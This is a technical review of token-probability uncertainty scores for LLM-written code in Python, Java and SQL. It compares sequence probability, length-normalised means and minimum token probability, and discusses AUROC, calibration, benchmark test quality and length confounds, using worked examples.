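# Token-probability uncertainty scores for LLM-generated code: sequence probability, minimum token probability and probability margin compared

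## Token probabilities, correct code and how a score is tested

A large language model (LLM) can write a program from a plain-language description, but some of its programs do not work. The model assigns a probability to each token, or small piece of text, that it produces. A token-probability uncertainty score reduces those probabilities to one number for the whole program. If the score is good, most programs with a high number work and most with a low number fail. A developer can use the number to decide which code to accept and which to check closely or discard.

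Sequence probability pools the token probabilities by multiplying them together, minimum token probability keeps only the lowest, and probability margin averages the gap between the probabilities of the model's first and second choices at each position. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Entropy*, compared versions of all three on five models from OpenAI and Google, using problems in Python, Java and SQL (the language for querying databases). The models date from 2024 and 2025, and their success varied a lot, with Gemini-2.5-Pro solving 91% of the Python problems and GPT-4o-mini solving 21% of the SQL ones.

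### How a model writes code

A model writes a program as a sequence of tokens, which are short strings such as a word, part of a word, a bracket or a run of spaces. In *MultiPL-E*, Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues (2022) describe how the network takes in the prompt and everything written so far, then outputs a probability for each token that could come next. A selection rule picks one token, the software adds it to the input, and this repeats until the model produces an end marker or a string that usually signals the end of a function. Without such a stop, the model may keep writing. When Cassano and colleagues gave a model called InCoder the first line of a function for the mean, it wrote that function, then functions for the variance, the standard deviation and several more.

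The number of tokens in a program depends partly on the model's tokenizer, which matters for any score that multiplies or averages over tokens. Work on Codex, OpenAI's 2021 code model, started from a tokenizer made for ordinary text, which used many tokens for indentation. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports that adding tokens for runs of spaces reduced the number needed for the same code by about 30%.

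The probabilities come from a standard formula. At each position the network computes a raw value $z_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these values into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$P(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature. At $T = 1$ the formula gives the model's own distribution, and lower temperatures shift more of the probability to the most likely tokens. Sampling draws the next token at random from the resulting distribution. As $T$ approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at every position.

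The token probability is the probability the model gave to a token it actually wrote, given the prompt and the tokens before it. For a prompt $x$ and a program with tokens $t_1, \dots, t_L$,

$$p_j = P(t_j \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{j-1}).$$

For a program generated by greedy decoding, each token's probability must come from the distribution before temperature scaling. Otherwise every chosen token would have probability 1, and all greedy programs would get the same score.

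In an invented example, a prompt asks for a function that returns true if a person is at least 18. The model has written `return age` and must choose an operator next. It gives `>=` a probability of 0.71, `>` 0.24 and `==` 0.02, and the rest is spread over other tokens. Greedy decoding picks `>=`, so the token probability at this position is 0.71. Sampling might instead pick `>`, with a token probability of 0.24, and the function would then be wrong only for age 18.

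The three operators and their probabilities are the top-K alternatives at that position, with K = 3. Bouchard and colleagues write the probabilities from highest to lowest as $p_{j,1}, p_{j,2}, \dots, p_{j,K}$, so under greedy decoding $p_j$ is $p_{j,1}$. Sequence probability and minimum token probability need only the $p_j$, while probability margin and the entropy scores also need the alternatives, which not every commercial service returns.

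The 0.71 is the probability that `>=` comes next in a file like this one, and it is calculated without running the function. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) focuses on this mismatch between the probabilities a model assigns while writing and the correctness of the finished program when it runs. There is some reason to expect a link, since a model that has seen many correct age checks should favour the correct operator, but only experiments can show how strong it is.

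Researchers don't fully agree on how to pick the tokens. Cassano and colleagues write that greedy decoding performs poorly in practice, and they sample instead. Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, decode greedily (temperature zero), arguing that this is the most accurate setting for writing a function in one attempt and that busy developers tend to look only at the first suggestion. Bouchard and colleagues also score one greedy program per problem. Chen and colleagues' measurements mostly reconcile the two approaches. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, a temperature of 0.2 worked best for a single attempt and 0.8 worked best for 100 attempts, because variety helps when only one attempt has to succeed.

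### The task a score has to do

Bouchard and colleagues define the task as scoring one program $y$, given its prompt $x$, with a number $s(y)$ between 0 and 1. The score should rank working programs above broken ones, and the scoring method cannot run the program or look at any tests.

Bouchard and colleagues recommend simply running the code when good tests and a safe place to run them exist, but often they don't. The program may depend on a private database or on software that is missing from the test machine, and some text-to-SQL systems have no trial run before a query is executed for real. A second model could write the tests, but they may miss the relevant cases or rest on the same misreading of the task as the code.

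A system can apply a rule to the score to decide what to do with a generated program. Rathnasuriya and Yang study a rule that either accepts the program or abstains. Spiess and colleagues imagine a development team that reviews high-scoring programs lightly, reviews middling ones carefully, and either rejects low-scoring ones or tries a new prompt.

Earlier work by Chen and colleagues used these probabilities to choose between programs. They had Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on stand-alone functions, write 100 programs for each problem and kept the one with the highest average log-probability. This solved 44.5% of the problems, compared with 37.7% for a single attempt. Choosing with the actual tests solved 77.5%, so the probabilities achieved only a small part of the possible gain.

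That experiment involves choosing among programs for the same problem. The task here puts one program per problem into a single list that mixes easy and hard problems. A score could do well on such a list just by being lower for hard problems, even if it were useless for choosing between two attempts at the same problem. Results from one setting therefore don't necessarily carry over to the other.

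Rathnasuriya and Yang treat a model's pass rate, the share of its programs on a benchmark that work, as separate from the ability to distinguish working programs from broken ones. A model that solves 90% of its problems can still give its failures the same scores as its successes.

### What counts as correct

A program is functionally correct if it passes all the tests for its task, and incorrect otherwise. For SQL, Bouchard and colleagues run the generated query and a reference query and compare the results.

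Earlier work often compared the text of a program with a reference solution. Chen and colleagues argued against this because many different programs can do the same thing. They found that incorrect Codex programs often resembled the reference more closely than correct ones. Spiess and colleagues had GPT-3.5 fill in missing lines in 50 open-source Python projects, and about half of the lines that passed the projects' tests differed from what the original programmer wrote.

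Tests are also imperfect, because there are usually too few of them. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from HumanEval, the benchmark that Chen and colleagues released with Codex. The task is to return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. ChatGPT's solution passed every test even though it converted the sorted list to a set, which loses the order.

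Liu and colleagues built a tool called EvalPlus to fix this. It uses ChatGPT to generate difficult inputs, alters them automatically to make many more, and compares the program's outputs with those of the reference solution. This raised the average number of tests per HumanEval task from 9.6 to 764.1. Across 26 models, the measured success rate fell by as much as 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts each model had. The ranking also changed, with two open models that had scored no higher than ChatGPT overtaking it. Some of HumanEval's reference solutions also turned out to be wrong.

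Correct code can also fail tests. A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, for instance because it depends on the network or on the order in which the tests run. In the line-completion experiment, 6.89% of the completions that exactly matched the original line still failed at least one test, and Spiess and colleagues traced this to flaky tests.

One problem specific to SQL is that a wrong query can return the right rows by luck. If the question asks for people aged 34 or over and the database happens to contain nobody younger, a query with no age condition returns the right rows. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, made small changes to correct queries and checked whether the results changed. Testing on a single database missed 5% of the altered queries, while testing on a set selected from 1,000 random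 databases caught more than 99%.

The reference query can also be wrong, so a correct query can be marked incorrect. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found annotation errors in 52.8% of the examples in BIRD Mini-Dev, an official subset of the BIRD benchmark. For example, one question asks about enrolment in grades 1 to 12, but its reference query uses a column that includes kindergarten. They then corrected 100 BIRD examples and reran 16 systems on them. CHESS's score rose from 62% to 81%, which moved it from seventh place to first.

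### The benchmarks

Eight benchmarks come up repeatedly in this literature.

- HumanEval+ consists of HumanEval's 164 hand-written Python problems with the larger test suites from Liu and colleagues.
- MBPP+ gives the same treatment to MBPP, a set of introductory Python problems; the EvalPlus project page lists 35 times more tests than in the original, and 378 tasks, down from 399 after the maintainers removed broken ones.
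- BigCodeBench has 1,140 Python tasks that draw on 139 software libraries, and it is hard for small models: the four that Rathnasuriya and Yang tested, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, passed between 6.5% and 23.8%.
- LiveCodeBench, by Jain, Han and colleagues (2024), collects problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and records their dates, so that researchers can leave out anything a model may have seen in training.
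- MultiPL-E translates HumanEval and MBPP from Python into 18 other languages by converting the function signatures, comments and tests, and Bouchard and colleagues use 386 of its Java problems.
- LiveSQLBench asks for database queries and other SQL operations in a single turn, as *BIRD-INTERACT* (2025) describes it, and the BIRD-Interact project page presents it as an evolving benchmark free of contamination from training data.
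- Spider, by Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), has 10,181 questions over 200 databases, and its test questions use databases that do not appear in the training set.
- BIRD has 12,751 questions over 95 databases, by the count in *Every Step Counts* (2026), and according to the paper that introduced it, *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (2023), it concentrates on large, messy databases and on questions that need outside knowledge.

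LiveCodeBench has about 17 tests per problem, so a pass on it is based on far fewer tests than a pass on HumanEval+. Where a contest site kept its tests hidden, Jain and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write small programs to generate test inputs.

### Testing whether a score ranks well

The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. To draw the curve, one lowers an acceptance threshold step by step and plots the share of correct programs above it against the share of incorrect programs above it. The area under the curve has a simpler meaning: it is the chance that a randomly chosen correct program scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. With $n_+$ correct programs and $n_-$ incorrect ones,

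$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i\ \text{correct}}\ \sum_{k\ \text{incorrect}} \left(\mathbb{1}(s_i > s_k) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}(s_i = s_k)\right),$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that the broken programs tend to score higher.

Suppose a model has written five programs with these invented scores.

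| Program | Tests | Score | Score squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | 0.95 | 0.9025 |
| B | fail | 0.90 | 0.8100 |
| C | pass | 0.85 | 0.7225 |
| D | pass | 0.80 | 0.6400 |
| E | fail | 0.60 | 0.3600 |

Three programs pass and two fail, which makes six pairs of one passing and one failing program. A ranks above both B and E, while C and D each rank above E but below B. The passing program ranks higher in four of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67.

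AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring scores between 0 and 1, taking their logarithms or applying any other transformation that preserves the order does not change it. It also needs no threshold, and a high pass rate does not raise it by itself. Rathnasuriya and Yang count failures as the positive class and reverse their scores so that higher means riskier. Together, these two changes leave AUROC the same, so their figures are on the same scale as those of Bouchard and colleagues.

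AUROC gets noisy when one group is small. Rathnasuriya and Yang left BigCodeBench out of their AUROC comparison because some of their models produced very few passing programs. LiveSQLBench has a milder version of this problem in Bouchard and colleagues' study, where GPT-4o-mini solved about 57 of the 270 problems. For groups of this size and an AUROC near 0.68, Hanley and McNeil's approximation gives a standard error of roughly 0.04, so the 95% interval extends about 0.08 either way. Comparing two scores on the same programs is somewhat more reliable than this interval suggests, because the same sampling variation affects both. Still, a gap of 0.02 on that benchmark is weak evidence that one score is better.

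Wrong test labels matter too. Suppose a share $a$ of the programs with the label "pass" are really broken, and a share $b$ of those with the label "fail" really work. If the mislabelled programs have the same spread of scores as other programs of their true kind, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (1 - a - b)\,(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5).$$

If a score's true AUROC is 0.80 and one in five "passing" programs is actually broken, the measured AUROC is 0.74, assuming these programs score like other broken ones. Bad labels therefore usually make a score look worse than it is. The assumption is doubtful, though, because a broken program that passes weak tests is probably almost right and may score higher than most broken programs. In that case, the measured AUROC falls by less.

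### Reading a score as a probability

Ranking is enough for deciding which programs to review first, but a rule such as "skip the review if the chance of a bug is under 5%" requires a calibrated score. If a score is calibrated, about 90% of the programs that score 0.9 should work. Spiess and colleagues compare this with a weather forecast, where it should rain on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast.

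Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a score is from this ideal. It sorts the $N$ programs into $m$ bins of similar scores, takes the gap between the average score and the share of correct programs in each bin, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{|S_i|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{corr}(S_i) - \text{conf}(S_i)\bigr|$$

Here $S_i$ is the set of programs in bin $i$, $\text{corr}$ is the share of them that work and $\text{conf}$ is their average score. A score can have an ECE of zero and still not separate programs that work from those that don't. For example, this happens if a model passes 72% of its tasks and every program gets a score of 0.72.

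The Brier score avoids bins. It is the mean squared error of the score, where $o_i$ is 1 if program $i$ works and 0 if it doesn't:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Both poor calibration and poor separation raise it. What counts as a low value depends on the pass rate $r$, since always predicting $r$ gives $B_{\text{ref}} = r(1-r)$. GPT-3.5 passes about 72% of MBPP, so the constant score of 0.72 already gets 0.72 × 0.28, or about 0.20. The Brier skill score measures the improvement over that baseline:

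$$\text{BSS} = \frac{B_{\text{ref}} - B}{B_{\text{ref}}}$$

A perfect score gets 1, and the constant prediction, which is the same for every program, gets 0. A negative value means the score does worse than that constant prediction. Small positive values can be useful. Spiess and colleagues mention that the German weather service takes 0.05 as its minimum for a good forecast.

For the five programs in the earlier example, the squared errors of the original scores are 0.0025, 0.81, 0.0225, 0.04 and 0.36, and their mean, the Brier score, is 0.247. Three of the five programs pass, so $B_{\text{ref}}$ is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the skill score is about −0.03. Predicting 60% for every program would have been slightly better. Squaring the scores lowers the Brier score to 0.200 and raises the skill score to about 0.17. The ranking doesn't change, so neither does the AUROC. The original scores were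 too high, averaging 0.82 against a pass rate of 0.60, and squaring brought them down.

Squaring has a less clear effect on ECE for the same data. With ten equal bins, ECE rises slightly, from 0.36 to 0.38, but with a single bin it falls from 0.22 to 0.09. Five programs are far too few for ten bins, but the choice of bins can also affect ECE on real benchmarks, as Spiess and colleagues note.

Squaring was an arbitrary choice that happened to help. Platt scaling does the same kind of thing systematically, by fitting a logistic curve to programs whose test results are already known:

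$$\hat{P}(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha z + \beta)}}$$

Here $z$ is the raw score, often on a logarithmic scale, and the fit chooses the slope $\alpha$ and the intercept $\beta$. Spiess and colleagues fit the curve on four fifths of their programs, apply it to the remaining fifth, and repeat until every program has been held out once, so that each program's probability comes from a curve fitted without it. This rescaling can make ECE deceptively low, which is one reason to report the skill score as well.

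A single fitted curve with a positive slope keeps the programs in the same order, so it doesn't change AUROC. Platt scaling can therefore correct scores that are too high overall, but no amount of rescaling can correct the pair in which broken program B outranks working program C. This is why studies report ranking and calibration separately, and why Bouchard and colleagues use AUROC as their main measure.

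## Sequence probability and length normalisation

How well a score ranks programs depends on the rule that combines the token probabilities. The most direct rule multiplies them. For a prompt $x$ and a program $y$ with $L$ tokens, the sequence probability is

$$\text{SP}(y;x) = \prod_{j=1}^{L} p_j.$$

Sequence probability is the chance that the model, sampling at temperature 1, would write exactly the given text. The chance that a sampled program works is instead the sum of the sequence probabilities of all the texts that pass the tests. If the model gives `total` and `result` equal probability as a variable name, each version of the program gets at most half of the probability, though both work equally well.

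A product of many numbers below 1 quickly becomes tiny. One thousand tokens at 0.90 give about $2 \times 10^{-46}$, which a computer working with 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. Software therefore adds logarithms instead:

$$\log \text{SP}(y;x) = \sum_{j=1}^{L} \log p_j$$

Taking logarithms also shows how much each token lowers the sum. With natural logarithms, a token with probability 0.99 lowers it by 0.010, a token at 0.90 by 0.105 and a token at 0.40 by 0.916. One token at 0.40 therefore lowers the sum as much as about 91 tokens at 0.99.

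### Dividing out the length

Long programs get low sequence probabilities even when every token has a fairly high probability. If a program has $L$ tokens and $h$ is the average of $-\log p_j$ over them, then $\text{SP} = e^{-Lh}$, so doubling $L$ lowers the score exactly as much as doubling $h$. At a typical token probability of 0.98, a program of 50 tokens gets 0.36 and a program of 200 tokens gets 0.018. If all programs had the same $h$, ranking them from highest to lowest sequence probability would rank them by length, shortest first.

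Length normalisation removes this effect by taking the $L$-th root of the product, which gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

$$\text{LNSP}(y;x) = \left(\prod_{j=1}^{L} p_j\right)^{1/L} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} \log p_j\right)$$

The geometric mean of the token probabilities is the length-normalised sequence probability. Its logarithm is the average log-probability that Chen and colleagues used to choose among 100 Codex programs. Its reciprocal is perplexity, a common measure of how well a language model predicts a text. All three rank programs in the same order, except that perplexity reverses it. Bouchard and colleagues define both the product and the geometric mean but report results only for the geometric mean.

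Length normalisation is older than code-writing LLMs. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem of length bias to machine translation, where Murray and Chiang (2018) described how models give long outputs disproportionately low probabilities. Fomicheva and colleagues (2020) then used per-token averages to judge translation quality.

Bouchard and colleagues cite Malinin and Gales (2020) for the normalised score. In *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, Malinin and Gales studied ensembles of translation and speech recognition models. A model's distribution over long sequences can have higher entropy than its distribution over short ones, so they divided every sequence-level measure by the sequence length to compare outputs of different lengths. They called the result a rate.

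Malinin and Gales also tested whether this helps. They sorted outputs by uncertainty, replaced the most uncertain ones with reference answers, and measured how quickly the average quality improved. On their scale, 0 means the uncertainty score is useless and 100 means it is perfect. Dividing the log-probability by length improved the result on all five test sets in that comparison, including from 56.3 to 68.5 on clean audiobook recordings, from 26.6 to 66.8 on meeting recordings, and from 30.7 to 46.6 on English-to-German news translation.

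There is good reason to doubt that the same gain carries over to code, because correctness is measured differently. For speech, Malinin and Gales used word error rate, which divides the number of mistakes by the number of words, whereas a program is either correct or not. If every token independently has a 1% chance of being a fatal mistake, the expected error rate per token is 1% at any length, but the chance of a program with no mistakes falls from 90% at 10 tokens to 37% at 100. A per-token average therefore suits word error rate, while the product of token probabilities suits all-or-nothing correctness. Real mistakes aren't independent, and many low-probability tokens are harmless, so this is only an argument for testing both.

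### Two programs and a doubtful token

In another invented example, program A has ten tokens, nine with probability 0.99 and one with 0.40. Program B also has ten tokens, all with probability 0.90. A third program, long A, has the same doubtful token as A plus 99 tokens with probability 0.99.

| Program | Token probabilities | Product | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | nine at 0.99, one at 0.40 | 0.365 | 0.904 | 0.931 |
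| B | ten at 0.90 | 0.349 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Long A | 99 at 0.99, one at 0.40 | 0.148 | 0.981 | 0.984 |

A and B have the same length, so the product and the geometric mean must rank them in the same order. Both rank A slightly higher. Long A's product is less than half of B's, because each of the 90 extra tokens lowers it by another 1%. But its geometric mean is far above B's, because the doubtful token is now one of 100 tokens in the average instead of one of 10.

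Whether that is an improvement depends on what the doubtful token does. If it is a choice between `>=` and `>`, long A is just as likely as A to contain the wrong operator, but its score of 0.98 does not reflect that risk. The product can be low even when a program has no doubtful token. A program of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.99, has a product of 0.366, almost the same as A's. The product alone therefore cannot distinguish one serious doubt from many tiny ones.

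Code contains many nearly certain tokens, such as closing brackets, indentation and the second mention of a variable. A token with probability 1 leaves the product unchanged but raises the geometric mean. Adding ten such tokens to A keeps its product at 0.365 and raises its geometric mean from 0.904 to 0.951. A tokenizer that splits indentation into many small tokens can have nearly the same effect without changing the program's text, so geometric means from models with different tokenizers aren't strictly comparable.

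*Code Is More Than Text* (2026) scored programs by their $K$ most uncertain tokens, measuring uncertainty by entropy (how widely the model spreads its probability at a position). AUROC rose steadily as $K$ went from 1 to 5 and then levelled off. The paper's explanation is that a few fragile tokens hold most of the useful information and that routine tokens dilute it. The levelling-off fits the first claim better than the second, since adding more tokens didn't raise AUROC but didn't clearly lower it either.

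### Geometric and arithmetic means

Some studies average the token probabilities themselves instead of their logarithms. The average token probability is the arithmetic mean:

$$\text{ATP}(y;x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} p_j$$

The arithmetic mean is never lower than the geometric mean, and equals it only when all the token probabilities are equal, as in program B. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the geometric mean as sensitive to small probabilities and the arithmetic mean as sensitive to large ones.

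If the probability of A's doubtful token falls from 0.40 to 0.10, A's geometric mean drops from 0.904 to 0.787, well below B's 0.900. Its arithmetic mean drops only from 0.931 to 0.901, which still puts A just ahead of B. If the token's probability fell to zero, the arithmetic mean would fall by only another 0.01, while the geometric mean would fall to zero. The arithmetic mean therefore dilutes the effect of a very unlikely token even in a short program, and both means dilute it in a long one.

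### What normalisation may throw away

Length normalisation is meant to prevent a score from penalising a program just for being long. But length can also be evidence that a program is wrong, because harder tasks often need longer programs, and longer programs give the model more chances to make a mistake. If long programs fail more often, a score that ignores length discards useful information.

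Vashurin and colleagues studied how uncertainty scores vary with output length in tasks other than code. They had Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, translate texts, summarise news articles and solve school maths problems, then fitted a straight line to each score against output length. Longer outputs looked less certain when measured by sequence probability, as expected, but more certain when measured by perplexity. One likely reason for the perplexity trend is that later tokens are easier to predict, because the earlier ones narrow down what can follow.

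Translation quality had almost no relation to length, so the length trend in either score was just noise in that task. On the maths problems, accuracy tended to fall as the answers got longer, so the product's penalty on long answers matches the trend in accuracy, while a normalised score that rises with length runs against it. Programming problems probably resemble the maths problems more than the translations, since a translation's length mostly depends on the length of the original sentence.

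### Four ways of pooling, tested on SQL

*Text-to-SQL Calibration* (Ramachandran and Sarawagi, 2024) gives the fullest comparison of the product with other ways of pooling token probabilities for code. It compares the product, geometric mean, arithmetic mean and minimum on 1,034 questions from Spider, covering 20 databases, and 1,534 from BIRD, covering 11.

CodeS, a model made for SQL, and an OpenAI model wrote the SQL. The paper calls the OpenAI model GPT-4 but identifies it in its set-up as gpt-3.5-turbo-16k. The correctness check ignored row and column order. The OpenAI model got 77.6% right on Spider and 43.1% on BIRD, while CodeS got 59.1% and 19.6%.

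In a separate step, Ramachandran and Sarawagi gave each finished query, together with the question and a description of the database, to four open models and recorded the probability that each model assigned to every token of the query. The models were Llama 3.1 (8 billion and 70 billion parameters), CodeS (7 billion) and the code model Codestral (22 billion). Most of the probabilities therefore come from a model that didn't write the query. They are still usable as scores, but the results may not transfer fully to models that score their own code.

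The AUROC values, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, were as follows.

| Benchmark | Scoring model | Product | Minimum | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | Llama 8B | 0.785 | 0.689 | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| Spider | Llama 70B | 0.797 | 0.655 | 0.603 | 0.580 |
| Spider | CodeS | 0.746 | 0.636 | 0.541 | 0.539 |
| Spider | Codestral | 0.788 | 0.663 | 0.606 | 0.598 |
| BIRD | Llama 8B | 0.746 | 0.667 | 0.717 | 0.697 |
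| BIRD | Llama 70B | 0.747 | 0.655 | 0.708 | 0.692 |
| BIRD | CodeS | 0.730 | 0.651 | 0.618 | 0.631 |
| BIRD | Codestral | 0.757 | 0.670 | 0.705 | 0.694 |

The product came first in all eight comparisons, by 0.10 to 0.14 on Spider and by 0.03 to 0.08 on BIRD. The order of the others varied more. In their discussion, Ramachandran and Sarawagi rank the minimum second, ahead of both means. That holds for Spider, but on BIRD the minimum came second only with CodeS and last with the other three scoring models.

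*Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) found even smaller differences between these three. It pooled token probabilities over lines of code and whole problems. The minimum was better calibrated than either mean before rescaling, but the pooling methods were essentially equivalent afterwards.

Ramachandran and Sarawagi also asked a model whether a query was correct and used the probability of its answer as the score. With Llama 8B this was useless on Spider, at 0.489. With Llama 70B it was slightly better than the product on Spider, at 0.804, and clearly better on BIRD, at 0.796. So the product's advantage over direct questioning depends on the size of the judging model.

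Part of the ranking may come from mixing the two writers' queries. The product's raw calibration error with Llama 8B was 68.2 percentage points on Spider, almost exactly the two writers' average pass rate, as would be expected if the test pooled their queries and nearly all the products were close to zero. A score can then do fairly well just by separating the stronger writer's queries from the weaker one's. Based on the pass rates, a score that only separated the writers, and did so perfectly, would have an AUROC of about 0.61 on Spider and 0.64 on BIRD. It is unknown how well the real scores separated the writers.

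Differences in difficulty between databases seem to explain much less. The paper lists results for each database separately, using the product with Llama 70B. The median AUROC within a database was about 0.83 on Spider and 0.75 on BIRD, no worse than the figures for the whole lists. But results varied widely between databases. On Spider, AUROC ranged from 0.555 for a database about courses and teachers to 0.927 for two others, one of them about poker players.

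### Is the product just measuring length?

Since $\text{SP} = \text{LNSP}^L$, where $L$ is the number of tokens, the product and the geometric mean always rank queries of equal length in the same order. The product's lead over the geometric mean, 0.17 to 0.22 on Spider and 0.05 to 0.10 on BIRD, must therefore come from comparisons between queries of different lengths.

There are two possible explanations for the product's advantage over the geometric mean. Long queries may be wrong more often, in which case much of the advantage would come from token count alone. Or routine tokens may inflate the geometric mean of long queries, as in long A, and the product may only correct for this. If the first explanation is right, length alone should rank the queries well, but the second could hold even if length ranked them no better than guessing. Ramachandran and Sarawagi report no length-only score,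 so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

Spiess and colleagues include a length baseline, the number of characters in the program. For GPT-3.5's programs, it had an AUROC of 0.64 on HumanEval and 0.61 on MBPP, slightly better than the average token probability on both. For Codex's programs, it had 0.51 and 0.50, no better than guessing. The direction of the GPT-3.5 result is puzzling. By their definition, the longest program gets the highest score, so longer programs should have passed more often. Yet the product of token probabilities, which penalises length, reached 0.77 on the same HumanEval programs.

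*Code-MUE* (2026) also does not support using length as a general uncertainty score. On CodeNet, a collection of programming problems, a length score had AUROCs between 0.37 and 0.54 across eight models. A score based on logits, the raw values behind the token probabilities, ranged from 0.33 to 0.47 on the seven models with results. Almost all of these values are below 0.5, so reversing the rankings would have improved most of them.

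Comparing a length score with a probability score shows whether length is informative, but not how well the probability score performs once length is held fixed. *U-Space* (2026) tested this on models' written-out reasoning. Before the control for length, length alone had an AUROC of 0.686, practically the same as a trained method at 0.688. After the control, it fell to 0.524. Some of the other scores that had looked good also turned out to have mostly been measuring length. With length controlled, three more elaborate methods did worse than plain predictive entropy in eight of nine comparisons, while the paper's own method lost only 1.8 percentage points.

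Wrong labels can cause a further problem when the labelling mistakes are related to the uncertainty score. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when both depend on answer length. They tested this in question answering, where many studies grade an answer by its overlap with a reference text. Under some of those overlap measures, answer length alone was a competitive uncertainty score. Grades from another language model agreed better with human judges, and under those grades length ranked last.

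Test suites don't compare wording, so this distortion should be weaker for code. A milder version could still occur because a long program with many branches has more places where a bug can escape the tests. Broken long programs would then pass too often, making the product of token probabilities look worse than it is.

Vashurin and colleagues offer a correction that could be adapted to programs. They fit a line that predicts the uncertainty score $u$ from the length and subtract the prediction:

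$$u_{\text{corrected}} = u - (\alpha L + \beta)$$

For tasks where quality itself changes with length, they fit a second line to labelled examples and add that trend back. This keeps the part of the length effect that predicts mistakes and drops the rest. They report consistent improvements on translation, summarisation and maths, but didn't test code.

These studies already collect the data needed for a direct check on code. A logistic regression on token count alone would show how well length predicts whether the code passes, and adding the average log-probability to it would show what the model's confidence contributes beyond length. None of the three code studies with a length score or a product of token probabilities reports such a fit.

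## Minimum token probability

The geometric and arithmetic means can both hide one doubtful token among many confident ones. Minimum token probability keeps only the lowest token probability in the program:

$$\text{MTP}(y;x) = \min_{j} p_j$$

Programs A and B from the earlier example have almost the same geometric mean, but A's minimum is 0.40, because of its one low-probability token, while B's is 0.90. Long A's minimum is also 0.40, because adding high-probability tokens cannot raise a minimum.

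For any program, the product, the minimum and the two means always fall in the same order:

$$\text{SP} \le \text{MTP} \le \text{LNSP} \le \text{ATP}$$

Sequence probability, the product of all the token probabilities, is never higher than the minimum token probability, and the average token probability is never lower. On a logarithmic scale, sequence probability adds up every token's penalty (its negative log probability), while the minimum keeps only the largest penalty.

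Tokens with probability 1, such as predictable brackets and indentation, don't affect the minimum. The choice of tokenizer can still change it. One tokenizer might treat a function name as a single token with probability 0.40, and another might split it into two tokens with probability 0.63 each. The product is still about 0.40, but the minimum rises to 0.63.

### The weakest-link argument

One wrong operator or index can break an otherwise correct program. A low probability at that one token may therefore predict failure better than the average probability over the whole program. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme (2022) made this argument in *Calibrated Interpretation* for semantic parsing, which translates sentences into executable programs. They wrote that "a prediction is only as good as its weakest link", and that averaging can hide a low-probability token because syntax makes many of the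 others easy to predict.

One study compared the minimum token probability with the mean on SMCalFlow, a collection of requests to a digital assistant. A program counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. For BART-large, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 6.2 percentage points with the minimum and 16.9 with the mean. For T5-large, the errors were 8.3 and 18.0. For MISO, which builds the program as a graph, they were nearly equal, at 5.6 and 5.5.

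Comparing the mean and minimum token probabilities with the success rate tests only their calibration and doesn't show which score ranks programs better. A mean over many easy tokens is close to 1 for almost every program, so it will usually exceed the success rate, while the minimum is lower by definition.

The three models were also unusually confident. Only a quarter of their SMCalFlow programs had a minimum token probability below 0.86. They had trained on more than 100,000 examples of one narrow command language, while a general-purpose model writing Python can write a program in many more ways.

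Bouchard and colleagues credit the score to Manakul and colleagues' *SelfCheckGPT* (2023), which is about false statements in prose. *SelfCheckGPT* checked 238 GPT-3 passages, mostly about individual people, sentence by sentence. The minimum tends to fall as text gets longer, and a program can have far more tokens than a sentence.

Somov and Tutubalina (2025), in *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems*, applied the weakest-link argument to database queries. They scored each query by the entropy of its most uncertain token and fitted a filter to reject queries that were probably wrong. With T5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, the filter caught 92% of errors on questions about hospital records, and the share of questions with a correct query fell only from 71% to 63%. On databases that the model had not seen in training, the filter caught 82% of errors, but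 that share fell from 71% to 27%. Apparently, most of the correct queries in that setting also contained a very uncertain token.

The argument also assumes that a few wrong tokens cause each failure. For *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, Gros and Devanbu had GPT-4o write functions for four benchmarks, then asked two stronger models to fix each failing program with as few changes as possible. Successful fixes changed an average of 7.5 tokens (16% of the program) on HumanEval+ and 97 tokens (46%) on LiveCodeBench.

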